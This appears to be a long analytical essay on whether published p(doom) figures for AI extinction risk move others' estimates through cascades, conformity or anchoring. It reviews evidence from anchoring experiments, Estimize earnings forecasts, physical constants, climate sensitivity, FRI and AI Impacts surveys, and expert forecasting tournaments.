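People who follow a cascade believe that the others are probably right, but agreement can have other causes. *Group-Decision Making With Balanced Procedures* (Boyer-Kassem and Imbert, 2024) describes conformity as publicly agreeing with the group because of social pressure while privately disagreeing. In reputational copying, people follow others because being wrong alone would make them look worse than being wrong in company.

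Cascades, conformity and reputational herding should respond differently to new evidence. A little public evidence can break a cascade, whereas Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch argue that agreement based on social pressure becomes more stable as more people join. If an entire community kept giving a p(doom) of about 10% through a series of surprising public results, a cascade would be an unlikely explanation. Conformity or concern for reputation would fit better, but so would a sincere belief that the results had little bearing on extinction.

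Published p(doom) figures differ too much to belong to a single cascade, but there could be separate cascades in different communities. In Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch's model, two groups with equally good evidence can settle on opposite choices because different people happened to choose first. An AI safety forum and a chip company might likewise each develop a consensus from a few early opinions. They might also disagree because they have different evidence, or because they attract people who already held those views. Comparing their public figures can't distinguish these explanations, but knowing what members of each group thought before they joined would help.

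## Anchoring on published numbers where the truth later became known

In an informational cascade, people follow earlier choices because those choices contain some evidence. A number can also influence people who know it contains none. Tversky and Kahneman (1974) demonstrated this in *Judgment under Uncertainty* by spinning a wheel of fortune in front of participants to produce a number between 0 and 100. Participants judged whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 in the group whose number was 10, and 45 in the group whose number was 65. Paying people for accuracy didn't reduce the effect.

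The anchoring index expresses the size of the effect by dividing the difference between the estimates by the difference between the anchors:

(45 − 25)/(65 − 10) = 20/55 ≈ 0.36

An index of 0 means the anchor made no difference, and an index of 1 means the estimates were as far apart as the anchors. All of the 0.36 here is bias, because the spin of a wheel contains no information about the United Nations.

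### Separating anchoring from learning

A published p(doom) differs from a number on a wheel because the person who gave it may know something. Moving towards it can be correct, and only movement beyond what the figure is worth as evidence counts as anchoring. Da and Huang (2019), in *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds*, use a standard formula for how far a person should move:

best estimate = h × own estimate + (1 − h) × published estimate

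Here, h is the precision of the person's own estimate divided by the sum of both estimates' precisions, where precision is 1 divided by the expected squared error. The formula assumes both estimates are unbiased and their errors are independent.

Suppose a reader's own estimate of p(doom) is 30% and they see a published estimate of 10%. If the two estimates are equally precise, h is one half and the reader should move to 20%. A reader who moves to 14% has gone 6 points too far because of anchoring. But if the published estimate's typical error is half as large as the reader's, its precision is four times as great. The best estimate is then 14%, so the same move shows no bias.

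Nobody knows how precise any p(doom) is, so researchers can't calculate how far someone should shift toward a published one. They can instead present the same number as coming from different sources. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, used this design to test AI language models on factual questions. Each question had a high anchor, 1.5 times the true value, and a low one, the true value divided by 1.5. Jhang attributed the same anchor to an unrelated random-number generator in one condition and to a reliable reference source in another.

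If the true value is 300, the anchors are 450 and 200. Suppose the average estimates are 330 and 270 when the anchors are random, and 400 and 225 when they come from the reliable source. On the logarithmic scale that Jhang uses, the anchoring index is about 0.25 for the random numbers and 0.71 for the reliable ones. The 0.25 is anchoring, and the extra 0.46 is a response to the source, which could still be too strong or too weak. If the two indexes were equal, respondents would be ignoring where the numbers came from, and it would be hard to call any of the movement learning.

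Some projects, such as the one Harford describes, use language models to forecast AI risk, so it matters whether these models anchor. Jhang cites earlier studies with conflicting results. One found that larger models and reasoning models were less susceptible to anchoring, while another found that stronger GPT models kept anchoring even when researchers told them to ignore the number.

### Replications and expertise

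Anchoring has replicated better than many famous results in psychology. In 2014, the Many Labs project repeated 13 effects with more than 6,000 people in 36 samples, and its four anchoring questions produced some of the largest effects. However, its anchors were true statements. For example, some participants were told that San Francisco is more than 1,500 miles from New York, and others that it is less than 6,000 miles away. People could reasonably have taken these as hints about the answer, so while the replication is strong evidence that such numbers move estimates, it is weaker evidence that all of the movement is bias.

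The evidence on experts is ambiguous in the same way. In 1987, Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale asked estate agents and students to value a house after visiting it and reading information about it, including an asking price that the researchers varied. Both groups valued the house more highly when the asking price was higher. But an asking price is normally informative, so the agents may have had good reason to use it.

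In an experiment that Birte Englich, Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack published in 2006, German legal professionals rolled loaded dice before choosing a sentence for a shoplifter. They chose about eight months on average after a high roll and five after a low one, although they could see that the number came from dice. Only a few dozen people took part, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but the result suggests that professional training doesn't reliably protect people from anchoring.

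Tversky and Kahneman argue that people can also anchor on numbers they produce themselves. In one experiment they describe, most participants preferred betting on drawing a red marble seven times in a row from a bag that was 90% red to betting on a single red draw from a bag that was half red, even though the run of seven has only a 48% chance. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people start from the 90% and don't adjust far enough. Someone who judges p(doom) intuitively could make the same kind of mistake even if other people's estimates were hidden. They could arrive at too high a figure by considering a chain of likely steps, or too low a figure by considering many separate, unlikely routes to catastrophe.

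### Earnings forecasts on Estimize

Estimize is a website where professionals, students and other members of the public forecast companies' quarterly earnings per share. Before entering a forecast, users used to be able to see everyone else's forecasts and the site's current average, which Da and Huang call the consensus. Each company reports its actual earnings soon afterwards, so researchers can check the accuracy of both the individual forecasts and the consensus.

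Da and Huang first analyzed 2,147 earnings announcements from March 2012 to March 2015, using logs of which users had opened the page showing other people's forecasts. Individual forecasts had errors about 0.7 cents smaller when the user had opened the page. But the consensus was about 3.8 cents less accurate when everyone had looked than when nobody had, a large difference given that the median error was three cents. This doesn't establish that looking made the consensus less accurate, since users might have looked mainly when they had little information of their own.

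In 2015, Da and Huang therefore ran an experiment with the site. For randomly chosen stocks, the site hid the other forecasts from randomly chosen users until they had entered their own. Da and Huang paired each of these blind forecasts with one made within 24 hours by a different user who could see the other forecasts. They kept the 103 announcements that had at least 15 such pairs.

Users who could see the page were individually more accurate by about 0.2 cents, and the spread of their forecasts was 11% smaller. But the average of the blind forecasts was more accurate for 62 of the 103 announcements. If the two averages were equally good, a result at least this favorable to the blind forecasts would occur about 2% of the time. This is reasonable evidence, but far weaker than the probability of less than 0.01% that Da and Huang report would imply.

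The site then showed the blind users the other forecasts and let them revise their own. In a pilot with 13 companies, the blind consensus was more accurate than the revised one for 10 companies and less accurate for two, with one tie. Most of the differences were tiny (for Apple, the errors were 7.44 and 7.45 cents), but the blind consensus was worse for the drug company Gilead by almost as much as it was better for the 10 companies combined. Averaged over all 13 companies, both consensuses were off by about 22.9 cents.

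In November 2015, Estimize made all first forecasts blind. Its consensus had previously beaten the Wall Street consensus 57% of the time, and it did so 64% of the time over the following year. This comparison has no control group, so other changes to the site or its users could have contributed.

Shared evidence can't easily explain the experimental result. Blind users still saw past earnings and the Wall Street consensus, and chance alone determined who saw the other users' forecasts. Anchoring doesn't explain it well either, because users who could see the page moved towards the consensus, on average, by less than its evidence justified. Da and Huang estimated how much weight forecasters gave their own information compared with the ideal h in the formula above. Their figures imply that blind users gave it about three times the ideal weight, and users who could see the page gave it more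 than twice the ideal weight.

Seeing others' forecasts can still harm the consensus, because early forecasts then count more than once. As in a cascade, this can happen even if nobody is biased. Suppose two people have equally good, independent evidence. One forecasts $1.10. The other's evidence points to $0.90, but they see the $1.10 and correctly move halfway, to $1.00. The average of their forecasts is then $1.05 instead of $1.00, because the first person's evidence gets three quarters of the weight. The second person's expected squared error falls by half, but that of the average rises by 25%.

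Da and Huang also found that the Estimize users whose forecasts other people viewed most were no more accurate than the rest, even though the site scored everyone. Yet when these users forecast above or below the current consensus, the final consensus tended to move in the same direction. The attention a forecaster gets is therefore a doubtful guide to whose p(doom) is best.

### Physical constants

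Physicists who measure a constant can look up earlier published values and their error bars. In *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants* (2002, first published in 1986), Henrion and Fischhoff compared such values with later, better ones. *A selected history of expectation bias in physics*, by Jeng, describes Henrion and Fischhoff's graph of the speed of light, in which results twice gathered around one value for years and then jumped to a new one, often many error bars away. According to *Scientific progress goes zig-zag* (2016), a dip in the measured values in the 1930s and 1940s led some physicists to propose that the speed of light was changing.

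The error bars were also too narrow. The blog Overcoming Bias reports Henrion and Fischhoff's finding that 7% of 306 estimates of particle properties fell outside a 98% confidence interval, when only 2% should have. In seven other sets of estimates, the share ranged from 7% to 57%.

All of this could have happened without anyone leaning towards an earlier result. Jeng points out that narrow error bars don't necessarily indicate bias. Physicists can also share a faulty input. Robert Millikan's 1912 value for the charge of the electron was wrong by three standard deviations because it relied on a bad figure for the viscosity of air, and anyone else who used that figure would have made a similar error. The Particle Data Group, which compiles measurements of particles, usually attributes large jumps in its averages to new data and to the removal of older, less reliable results.

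Bailey (2016), in *Not Normal*, found the same clustering in a much larger set of 41,000 measurements from physics, medicine and comparisons between laboratories. Two measurements of the same physical quantity were more likely to agree if they had appeared close together in time, though Bailey found no such pattern in the medical data. He concludes that either expectations or common methods biased the results.

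Bailey's laboratory comparisons offer a rough control group, because their participants measured the same thing without knowing the expected value or each other's results. In 12% of pairs, the results differed by more than five times their combined uncertainty, compared with 2.4% in particle physics. This fits the idea that results agree too well when researchers have seen a published value. But many of the comparisons concerned chemistry or toxicology, where laboratories may have been worse at judging their own uncertainty.

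Several cases point more directly to expectations. Jeng describes experiments around 1915 on the electron's gyromagnetic ratio, a measure of its magnetism whose correct value is about 2. Albert Einstein and Wander de Haas expected 1 and reported 1.02. Samuel Barnett had independently obtained 2.0 and 2.3, but after hearing of their result he repeated his experiments and reported values between 1.1 and 1.4. Barnett may have been reasonable to trust Einstein's answer more than his own, but readers would have taken his new values as a second, independent measurement.

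Such a shift can occur without dishonesty if people check surprising results more carefully than expected ones. The historian Peter Galison suggests that Einstein and de Haas may have corrected the errors that made their value too high and left those that made it too low. Someone whose analysis gives a p(doom) of 60% when most colleagues say 10% may likewise search the argument for mistakes only until the figure falls.

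Physicists sometimes prevent this by hiding their results from themselves until the analysis is finished. A group led by William Fairbank reported charges on small metal spheres very close to one third of an electron's charge, as theory predicted for free quarks. They then added an unknown random number to their data, redid the calculations and removed the number only at the end. The new results were 0.19 and 0.25, which fitted no major theory. This is better evidence of expectation bias than clustering is, because the group's apparatus and methods stayed the same. The bias was towards a theoretical prediction rather than a rival's published measurement, although both give researchers a number to expect.

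Later measurements don't always cluster around published values. Measurements of the strength of gravity have disagreed for decades, and *CODATA Recommended Values of the Fundamental Physical Constants* (2024) multiplied the uncertainties of 16 of them by 3.9 to make them acceptably consistent. The physicists could see the earlier values and still published conflicting ones. *The physicists philosophy of physics* (2024) attributes much of the clustering in measurements of the speed of light to peer pressure, but attributes the changing estimates of the universe's rate of expansion largely to the discovery of systematic errors.

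### Climate sensitivity

Climate sensitivity is the eventual warming from a doubling of atmospheric carbon dioxide. It resembles p(doom) more than the speed of light does, because experts had to judge it from incomplete models and indirect evidence. In 1979, a committee led by the meteorologist Jule Charney estimated it at 1.5 to 4.5 °C. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, gave the same range in 2013.

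van der Sluijs, van Eijndhoven and Shackley studied this persistence in 1998. They found that scientists had kept the same numbers while the science behind them changed a great deal, and had adjusted what the range meant to accommodate new ideas. In their account, the range survived partly because it was useful. Modelers, assessors and policymakers could all work with it while attaching somewhat different meanings to it. Lahn, in *Boundary Objects*, treats it as an especially stable example of a boundary object, meaning something that different groups can share without agreeing on exactly what it is.

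Van der Sluijs and colleagues call the range an "anchoring device", meaning that it holds a community together, not that it is an anchor in Tversky and Kahneman's sense. Such a range could persist even if every member would privately give a different one. A p(doom) of 10% may work similarly, because people can agree on the figure while having different events and deadlines in mind.

*The Limits of Consensus* (Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues, 2007) describes something closer to anchoring in the psychological sense. It argues that the IPCC's emphasis on consensus fixed its numerical estimates in policymakers' minds and drew attention away from more extreme possibilities. This claim is about the estimates' readers, so it could be true even if the scientists had weighed their evidence perfectly.

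Carbon Brief's *How scientists estimate climate sensitivity* quotes the climate scientist Andrew Dessler, who thinks the 1979 range was "way, way too small" for what was known at the time. Suppose the evidence in 1979 supported a range of 0.5 to 7 °C. Scientists could then have learned a great deal over the following decades, enough to narrow the range to 1.5 to 4.5 °C, without the published numbers changing.

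The IPCC also departed from the range once, raising the lower end to 2 °C in 2007 before returning it to 1.5 °C in 2013. Carbon Brief's *Why low-end climate sensitivity can now be ruled out* attributes the reversal to conflicting evidence. Studies of historical temperatures gave best estimates of around 2 °C, while models and research on physical processes supported higher values. Widening the range was a sensible response, but it is less clear why the lower end returned to exactly the 1979 figure. The familiar figure may have influenced the choice, but a committee might also choose 1.5 just because it is a round number.

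In 2021, the IPCC narrowed its likely range for climate sensitivity to 2.5 to 4 °C, with a best estimate of 3 °C. Sherwood and Forest (2023) recount in *Can uncertainty in climate sensitivity be narrowed further?* that the IPCC relied on a major new assessment and concluded that climate sensitivity was much better known than before. The new range lies inside the old one, and its best estimate is the old midpoint. If the scientists did anchor on Charney's numbers, those numbers were good, and anchoring led to some unnecessary uncertainty rather than a wrong answer.

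A direct test of anchoring would have needed climate scientists who had never seen the 1979 range, and there can't have been many by the 1990s. The same problem affects anyone who studies p(doom) by comparing successive published figures. If the median stays near 10% for the next 20 years, people may have anchored on it, kept it because it was convenient to share, or repeatedly found that new evidence supported it. Climate scientists could eventually check their range against temperature records and studies of past climates, but there is no comparable record for p(doom).

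## Experiments on whether a stated number moves the public's AI risk estimates

Many members of the public have barely thought about human extinction, and a researcher can control what they see just before they answer, whereas climate scientists who had never seen the 1979 range were hard to find. Two organizations have asked members of the public for p(doom) twice and changed something in between. Neither was testing whether answers move toward published figures, but their results show how easily the public's answers change, often for reasons that have little to do with AI.

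### From 2% to one in 30 million

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran a tournament in which experts and superforecasters estimated the risk of human extinction, and it asked 912 college graduates some of the same questions. Most of the graduates were from the UK and the US, according to a summary by Williams. When FRI asked them for percentages, their median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 was 5% from all causes and 2% from AI.

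FRI then returned to the same pool of people and showed them ten examples of events with known probabilities. The examples included a coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person being killed by lightning in their lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). This time, respondents answered by filling in the X in "a 1-in-X chance".

| Extinction by 2100 | Median percentage | Median "1 in X" after the examples | Ratio |
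|---|---|---|---|
| From any cause | 5% (1 in 20) | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| From AI | 2% (1 in 50) | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

The second median for AI is a third of the chance that a random newborn becomes president. None of the examples that FRI has described were about AI, so they gave respondents no obvious reason to put the risk 600,000 times lower.

The ratio of the median for AI to the median for all causes hardly changed, going from two fifths in the first survey to half in the second. A ratio of medians needn't match any individual's view, but it suggests that people had a fairly stable sense of how AI compares with other dangers, even though they had almost no idea what number to put on the risk.

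The graduates' other answers don't fit together well either. Williams reports that their median predictions were 2500 for the year of human extinction and 9 billion for the number of people still to be born. At the current rate of about 130 million births a year, 9 billion people would be born in about 70 years, which would put extinction in the 2090s. If extinction has a 50% chance of happening by 2500 and the risk is the same every year, the chance by 2100 is about 11%, more than double the graduates' own estimate of 5%. FRI didn't ask for reasons, but a commenter on Williams's summary suspected that people had imagined an extinction scenario, guessed a year for it and stopped there.

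### The answer format and the examples

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) changed the answer format and added the examples at the same time, so the result can't show which change mattered. Commenters on FRI's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* disagreed about this. One called the result "incredibly strong evidence of anchoring bias" and thought the bias worked in both directions, because asking for a percentage pulls people towards numbers from 1 to 99. Another expected the examples of rare events to matter more than the format, and offered to bet on it.

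The first reader replied that the effect would probably persist with very few examples. People usually see odds such as one in a million in lotteries, and percentages in things like elections. To this reader, a 0.1% chance of extinction sounded low and a 1-in-1,000 chance sounded high, although the two are equal.

The second reader suggested two new surveys to settle the matter. One would keep the rare examples but write them as percentages, such as 0.0003% for lightning. The other would keep the 1-in-X format but use common examples, such as 1 in 6 for rolling a five and 1 in 100 for dying in a car accident. If only the first survey produced very low answers, that would suggest the examples were the cause. If only the second did, that would suggest the format was.

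FRI has since tested part of this, as its research director, Ezra Karger, described in an interview (Rodriguez and Harris 2024, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*). When FRI removed the rarest examples from the list, several respondents chose the lowest number that remained. Someone who answers this way gives an estimate 33 times higher when the list ends at 1 in 300,000 than when it ends at 1 in 10 million, even though they haven't changed their mind about the risk. Karger wasn't sure how to interpret these answers. The respondents may be very bad at judging small probabilities, or they may only be trying to say that the risk is very low.

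The examples therefore affect at least some answers, but Karger gave no medians for the shorter list, and FRI doesn't appear to have published a test that changes the format and the examples separately. *Input sought on next steps for the XPT* (Morris, 2023) proposed that FRI ask people whether a risk is higher or lower than a comparison such as death by lightning, and test forecasters in simulated worlds where the researchers know the true probabilities. Karger also described an experiment led by Pavel Atanasov in which early answers from a few hundred people suggested that some ways of asking about rare events produce more accurate forecasts than others.

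In November 2025, the forum post *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* revived the dispute by citing the 750,000-fold difference as proof that wording can bias a survey. An FRI researcher, writing in a personal capacity, replied that this confused the difficulty of measuring very low probabilities with framing, which is mainly about how a question is phrased. The researcher added that FRI was building tests of framing into its expert panel and would share the results later.

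That distinction matters when judging whether the examples did harm. An example like lightning gives no information about AI, but it can teach someone what "very unlikely" looks like as a number. Karger demonstrated this by asking Rodriguez for the chance that an American dies from a bee or wasp sting. Rodriguez guessed less than one in a million, then heard that the figure for lightning is about 1 in 300,000 and changed the guess to 1 in 70,000. Karger put the answer at around 1 in 50,000. The new guess went well past the lightning figure rather than just moving towards it, after Rodriguez reasoned that stings probably kill more people than lightning does. Karger cautioned that nobody yet knows whether such examples improve forecasts on average.

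They might work less well for extinction, which has no record of past cases to compare with lightning. The 1-in-30-million estimate could be closer to the truth than the 2% estimate or much further from it, and we can't tell which from the size of the change.

The surveys aren't direct evidence of herding, because neither the format nor the examples contained another person's p(doom), but they do suggest a way it could happen. People who read a published estimate of 10% learn someone's opinion about AI and also which part of the scale people use for this question. A skeptic who has seen only figures such as 10%, 25% and 50% might say 1% to mean "almost certainly not", but might have said one in a million after seeing a list of rare accidents. The published figures would then have raised the skeptic's answer even though the skeptic rejected all of them.

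### Estimates before and after an argument

AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, came closer to testing the effect of a stated p(doom), though by accident. The group's *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes four polls of about 570 Americans in total, 500 of them in the main poll. Participants estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause humanity to "go extinct or be substantially disempowered", read one of eleven arguments, rated how compelling it was, and then gave a second estimate. Ten of the arguments were about danger from AI, and the eleventh, a control, was only that AI might contribute a great deal to music production.

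In the main poll, 20% of participants raised their estimates, 15% lowered them and 65% did not change them. Excluding the control, p(doom) rose by an average of about 1.3 points. The median estimate was 11% and the mean was 24%, which suggests that a minority gave very high numbers.

Some of the movement was probably accidental. Participants answered with a text box, a slider or range buttons, and those with a slider changed their answers more often in both directions. AI Impacts notes that it's hard to return a slider to the same place without remembering the number. The control argument also makes the other results harder to trust. It ranked third from last for raising estimates but third for being compelling, so participants may have been rating whether they agreed with it rather than whether it had anything to do with extinction. One participant rated an argument four out of five and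 then lowered their p(doom) from 26% to 0%.

Small changes in what people read could reverse the result. In the first poll, where each argument came with counterarguments, 21 people lowered their estimates, seven raised them and 12 kept them the same. When AI Impacts removed the counterarguments from later polls, estimates rose overall.

Before reading any arguments, people who used the buttons gave substantially lower estimates than people who used a slider or typed a number. Nathan Young, who helped to run the polls, suggested that seeing buttons for "less than 1%" and "1–5%" made low answers more noticeable and more socially acceptable. If so, respondents inferred from the ranges which answers were normal, as with FRI's list of examples. A reader of another AI risk survey made a similar complaint about a list that had fourteen options below 10% and only two above 90%.

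Buttons may also have produced the 11% median. One of them covered the range from 5% to 25%, and to calculate the average change AI Impacts converted each range to roughly its geometric mean:

√(5 × 25) ≈ 11.2

If it used the same conversion for the median, the 11% might just be the number assigned to everyone who pressed that button. It would then be a mistake to quote 11% as the American public's typical p(doom), or to treat its closeness to Hinton and Hubinger's 10% as agreement.

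### The argument that cited experts

The argument from expert opinion did worst at raising estimates, worse even than the argument about music. This surprised AI Impacts, because people worried about AI often appeal to expert opinion in public.

Readers of the results suggested that participants may have lowered their estimates towards a number in the argument. According to one reader, the argument said that experts put "substantial credence (e.g. 5%)" on human extinction. Most participants had started above 5%. The exact wording is uncertain, because AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* gives the range as 0.4% to 5%. In either version, an argument intended to show that the danger is serious gave expert estimates that were lower than the typical participant's starting estimate.

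The explanation also makes a prediction about people who started below 5%, which is that they should have moved up. But some of them would have done so anyway. When answers contain random error, people with unusually low first answers tend to give higher second ones, and people with unusually high first answers tend to give lower ones. This is regression to the mean, and it would happen even if the argument had no effect. A third possibility is that citing experts annoyed people and lowered estimates across the board. The explanations differ most clearly for people who started a little above 5%:

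| First estimate | Pull towards 5% | Random error only | Reaction against experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Up | Up | Down |
| 10% | Down | Up | Down |
| 40% | Down | Down | Down |

The second column is based on the assumption that random error brings answers back towards the overall mean of 24%. To separate all three explanations, a researcher would have to compare people who started at about 1% and at about 10% with people who gave the same starting estimate as each group but read a different argument.

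AI Impacts has made the data public, but nobody appears to have published such an analysis, and one might not settle much. If the 500 participants in the main poll were divided evenly, about 45 people read each argument, and only about 16 of those changed their estimate. In a group of 45, the gap between the share moving up and the share moving down has a margin of error of about 17 percentage points, while the gap in the whole poll was only 5 points. Even if all eleven arguments had been equally persuasive, the one about experts would have had a 1-in-11 chance of finishing last. The buttons would also hide some of the relevant movement, since someone who went from 20% to 6% would have pressed the same button twice.

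The poll also lacked a comparison figure. If AI Impacts had shown two groups the same argument, one with 5% and the other with 50%, any difference between their second estimates would have been due to the number. One reader suggested instead quoting well-known people with more extreme views, such as Hinton, with LeCun as a contrast. This would be closer to what newspaper readers see, but it would change both the number and the person at once.

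Even if estimates clearly moved towards 5%, that wouldn't show anchoring, because a non-expert who says 24% has good reason to lower their estimate after learning that the typical expert says 5%.

### Randomized studies of AI forecasts

The closest randomized experiment used dates instead of probabilities. In March 2024, the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang surveyed 2,440 US adults. According to ScienceBlog, some read forecasts that human-level AI would arrive by 2026, others read forecasts for 2030 or 2060, and a control group saw no date.

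The forecasts had little effect. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* reports that people who read them expected automation somewhat sooner, but that their support for policies such as retraining or a universal basic income barely changed. UC Merced says that shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious about jobs, while ScienceBlog reports that the 2060 forecast caused more worry. The two accounts may be describing different comparisons, and neither suggests a large effect.

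The experiment shows that people can read a forecast about AI and keep most of their opinions. It's weak evidence about p(doom), because Menon and Zhang studied jobs and policy, on which people may already have firm views. The FRI graduates, by contrast, don't seem to have had a firm estimate of extinction risk.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) found a larger change, but without random assignment. Among 89 people who attended an event at Harvard, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power rose from 50% before the event to 70% afterwards. The attendees chose from ranges such as 40–60%, so the median could rise by 20 points if enough people moved up by a single range. They had also chosen to attend, and their starting estimates were far above the 5% median that AI researchers gave to a similar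 question in 2023. Because the study had no comparison group, it can't separate the effect of any number they heard from the effects of the arguments, the other people in the room or answering twice.

No published randomized experiment appears to have shown members of the public different p(doom) figures and then asked for their own estimates. The direct evidence on the public is therefore limited to a few dozen people's reactions to one sentence in the AI Impacts poll.

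### The missing experiment

In a simple experiment, researchers would randomly assign people to see no figure, 1%, 10% or 50%, then ask everyone for their own p(doom) using the same definition and deadline. People have published estimates near all three figures, so a sentence such as "one AI researcher puts the chance at 10%" could be true with any of them, if the published estimates used matching definitions. Respondents should type their answers into a box that accepts decimals, because buttons or a list of examples would show them numbers other than the one being tested.

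Two more groups could see 10% or 50% and be told that a computer had picked the number at random. The aim, as in Jhang's test of language models, would be to separate anchoring from a response to the number's source.

Half of the groups shown a real estimate would also see the name of the person who gave it. Participants shown Hinton's 10% and those shown Yudkowsky's 99.5% would then be responding to different people as well as different numbers. Researchers could partly avoid this by using only Hinton's name, since they could truthfully attribute to him either his own impression of above 50% or the lower figure he states publicly. They would need to explain this to participants afterwards. Hinton has not given a 1% estimate, so a group shown that number would need to see someone else's name.

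Researchers would also have to decide whether to ask for an estimate before showing the figure. Asking first reveals who started above or below the figure, which the AI Impacts explanation depends on. But people who have already typed 20% may repeat it to be consistent, and outside a survey people often see someone else's p(doom) before they have thought of their own. Asking a random half of participants for a first estimate would show how much difference asking first makes.

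The groups would have to be much larger than the ones in the AI Impacts poll. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two groups' averages, a common rule of thumb for the number of people in each group is

16 × (standard deviation/difference)²

If p(doom) answers have a standard deviation of 25 points, detecting a 5-point difference between groups takes 400 people per group. With 45 per group, the difference would have to be about 15 points to be detected. An experiment with nine groups (one shown no figure, six shown a figure from a named or unnamed source, and two shown random numbers) would need 3,600 people, about one and a half times as many as Menon and Zhang surveyed.

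After the publicity of September 2026, some people in the group shown no figure would remember one from the news. The experiment would then measure the effect of an additional number and might underestimate the effect of the first. Researchers could ask participants at the end which estimates they had heard before, and compare those who recalled one with those who didn't. That comparison would be weaker than the main one, because people who follow AI news differ from those who don't.

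Asking participants again two weeks later, without showing them the figure again, would help separate a lasting change from a brief one. Someone may type 12% because 10% is still on their mind, or because they think the researchers want an answer close to it, and both effects should fade. News about AI in the meantime would reach every group alike, so if similar people returned from each group, any remaining difference between the groups would come from the figure they saw.

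The later survey should also ask whether people think extinction from AI is more or less likely than extinction from nuclear war or a pandemic, and how worried they are. Axios reports that people outside the AI labs increasingly hear these warnings as a safety alarm, not as a thought experiment about probability, so a figure could make someone more worried without changing the number they give. A figure could also change how people use the percentage scale without changing what they believe about AI. This would be the case if people shown 50% gave much higher percentages than people shown 1%, but both groups ranked AI the same relative to the other dangers and were equally worried.

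## Whether experts and forecasters move towards published AI risk figures

Members of the public often make up a p(doom) on the spot, so their estimates may be easy to move. AI researchers and experienced forecasters are more likely to already have an estimate and reasons for it. FRI has twice asked such people to spend weeks or months discussing AI risk with others who disagreed, and both times the two sides stayed far apart.

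### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, 169 people took part in FRI's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which covered AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with FRI, counts 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. But the same write-up includes AI risk forecasts from 88 superforecasters, so the two numbers are probably swapped.

In the four-stage tournament, participants first made their own forecasts, then discussed the questions in teams and revised their answers. FRI gave prizes for good written arguments. It couldn't reward accuracy about 2100, so it used reciprocal scoring, in which participants also predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would say, and earned more if those predictions were close.

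| Final median forecast | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years, by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive, by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| The same, by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| The same, by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that experts and forecasters did not materially change each other's views in four months of discussion. This counts against strong herding between the two groups. If one group had started at 1% and the other at 9%, and everyone had moved a fifth of the way towards the other group at each of the three later stages, the groups would have finished at about 4.1% and 5.9%. The gap between them would have shrunk from 8 points to less than 2.

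The result is weaker evidence against herding because not everyone took part fully. One participant recalled that only about a third of their team joined the discussion, and others complained of careless answers. Some forecasters may not have moved towards others' estimates because they never read them.

### Influence that the tournament could miss

Earlier expert estimates may have influenced participants before the first stage. FRI gave them background material that included such estimates where they existed. According to one participant, the material on AI mentioned a 10% estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord and a similar one by Joe Carlsmith, a researcher who had written a long report on the risk. If people read these before making their first forecasts, comparing one stage with the next would miss the effect. Someone who would have said 40% on their own might have said 25% at the first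 stage and kept that estimate to the end, so the comparison would show no change.

The final medians for extinction were well below 10%, so the published estimates didn't pull everyone's extinction forecasts up to that level. But the participant, who had put the risk of extinction at 22%, suspected that others had taken 10% as the "doomer" position and not wanted to sound more extreme. The median can hide such an effect. If five experts would otherwise have said 0.5%, 1%, 3%, 30% and 60%, and the last two say 10% instead, the median stays at 3% while the mean falls from 18.9% to 4.9%.

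Experts and superforecasters could also have herded within their own groups while the two groups stayed apart. Hadshar notes that superforecasters are a fairly small social group and have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together. They did better than the experts at reciprocal scoring, but only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters' answers. The two groups were about equally good at predicting the experts' answers.

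People with high reciprocal scores gave lower estimates of extinction risk. The median estimate for extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088% among the top fifth of superforecasters and 0.24% among the top fifth of experts, a group of only five. These people may have been better forecasters, or they may have moved towards estimates they knew their peers held. They could also have scored well without special insight, because someone with a typical view will predict the group accurately by assuming that others share it.

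Karger and colleagues found that people who were very worried about AI overestimated how worried the others were. If these people wanted to fit in, they would have moved towards a consensus that did not exist. In principle, a group can therefore herd towards a number that few of its members believe.

Karger and colleagues think the lack of convergence would be puzzling if participants had weighed all the evidence even-handedly. They suggest that participants looked for evidence that supported their existing views, especially on distant questions where nobody could embarrass them by proving them wrong. As support, they note that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the long run but not the near future. But one would expect the same pattern from someone who sincerely believes the danger will come late.

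### Eight weeks of discussion in 2023

Some readers of the tournament results thought the two sides had not talked enough. FRI responded with a smaller, more intensive project in April and May 2023, which Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The project brought together 11 skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about AI, most of whom were recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the work. The typical skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical concerned participant spent 31. These hours included regular video calls with someone from the other side.

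They estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

| Group | Median before | Median after | Mean before | Mean after | Range before | Range after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% | 0.0000001% to 3% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% | 4% to 65% | 2.4% to 55% |

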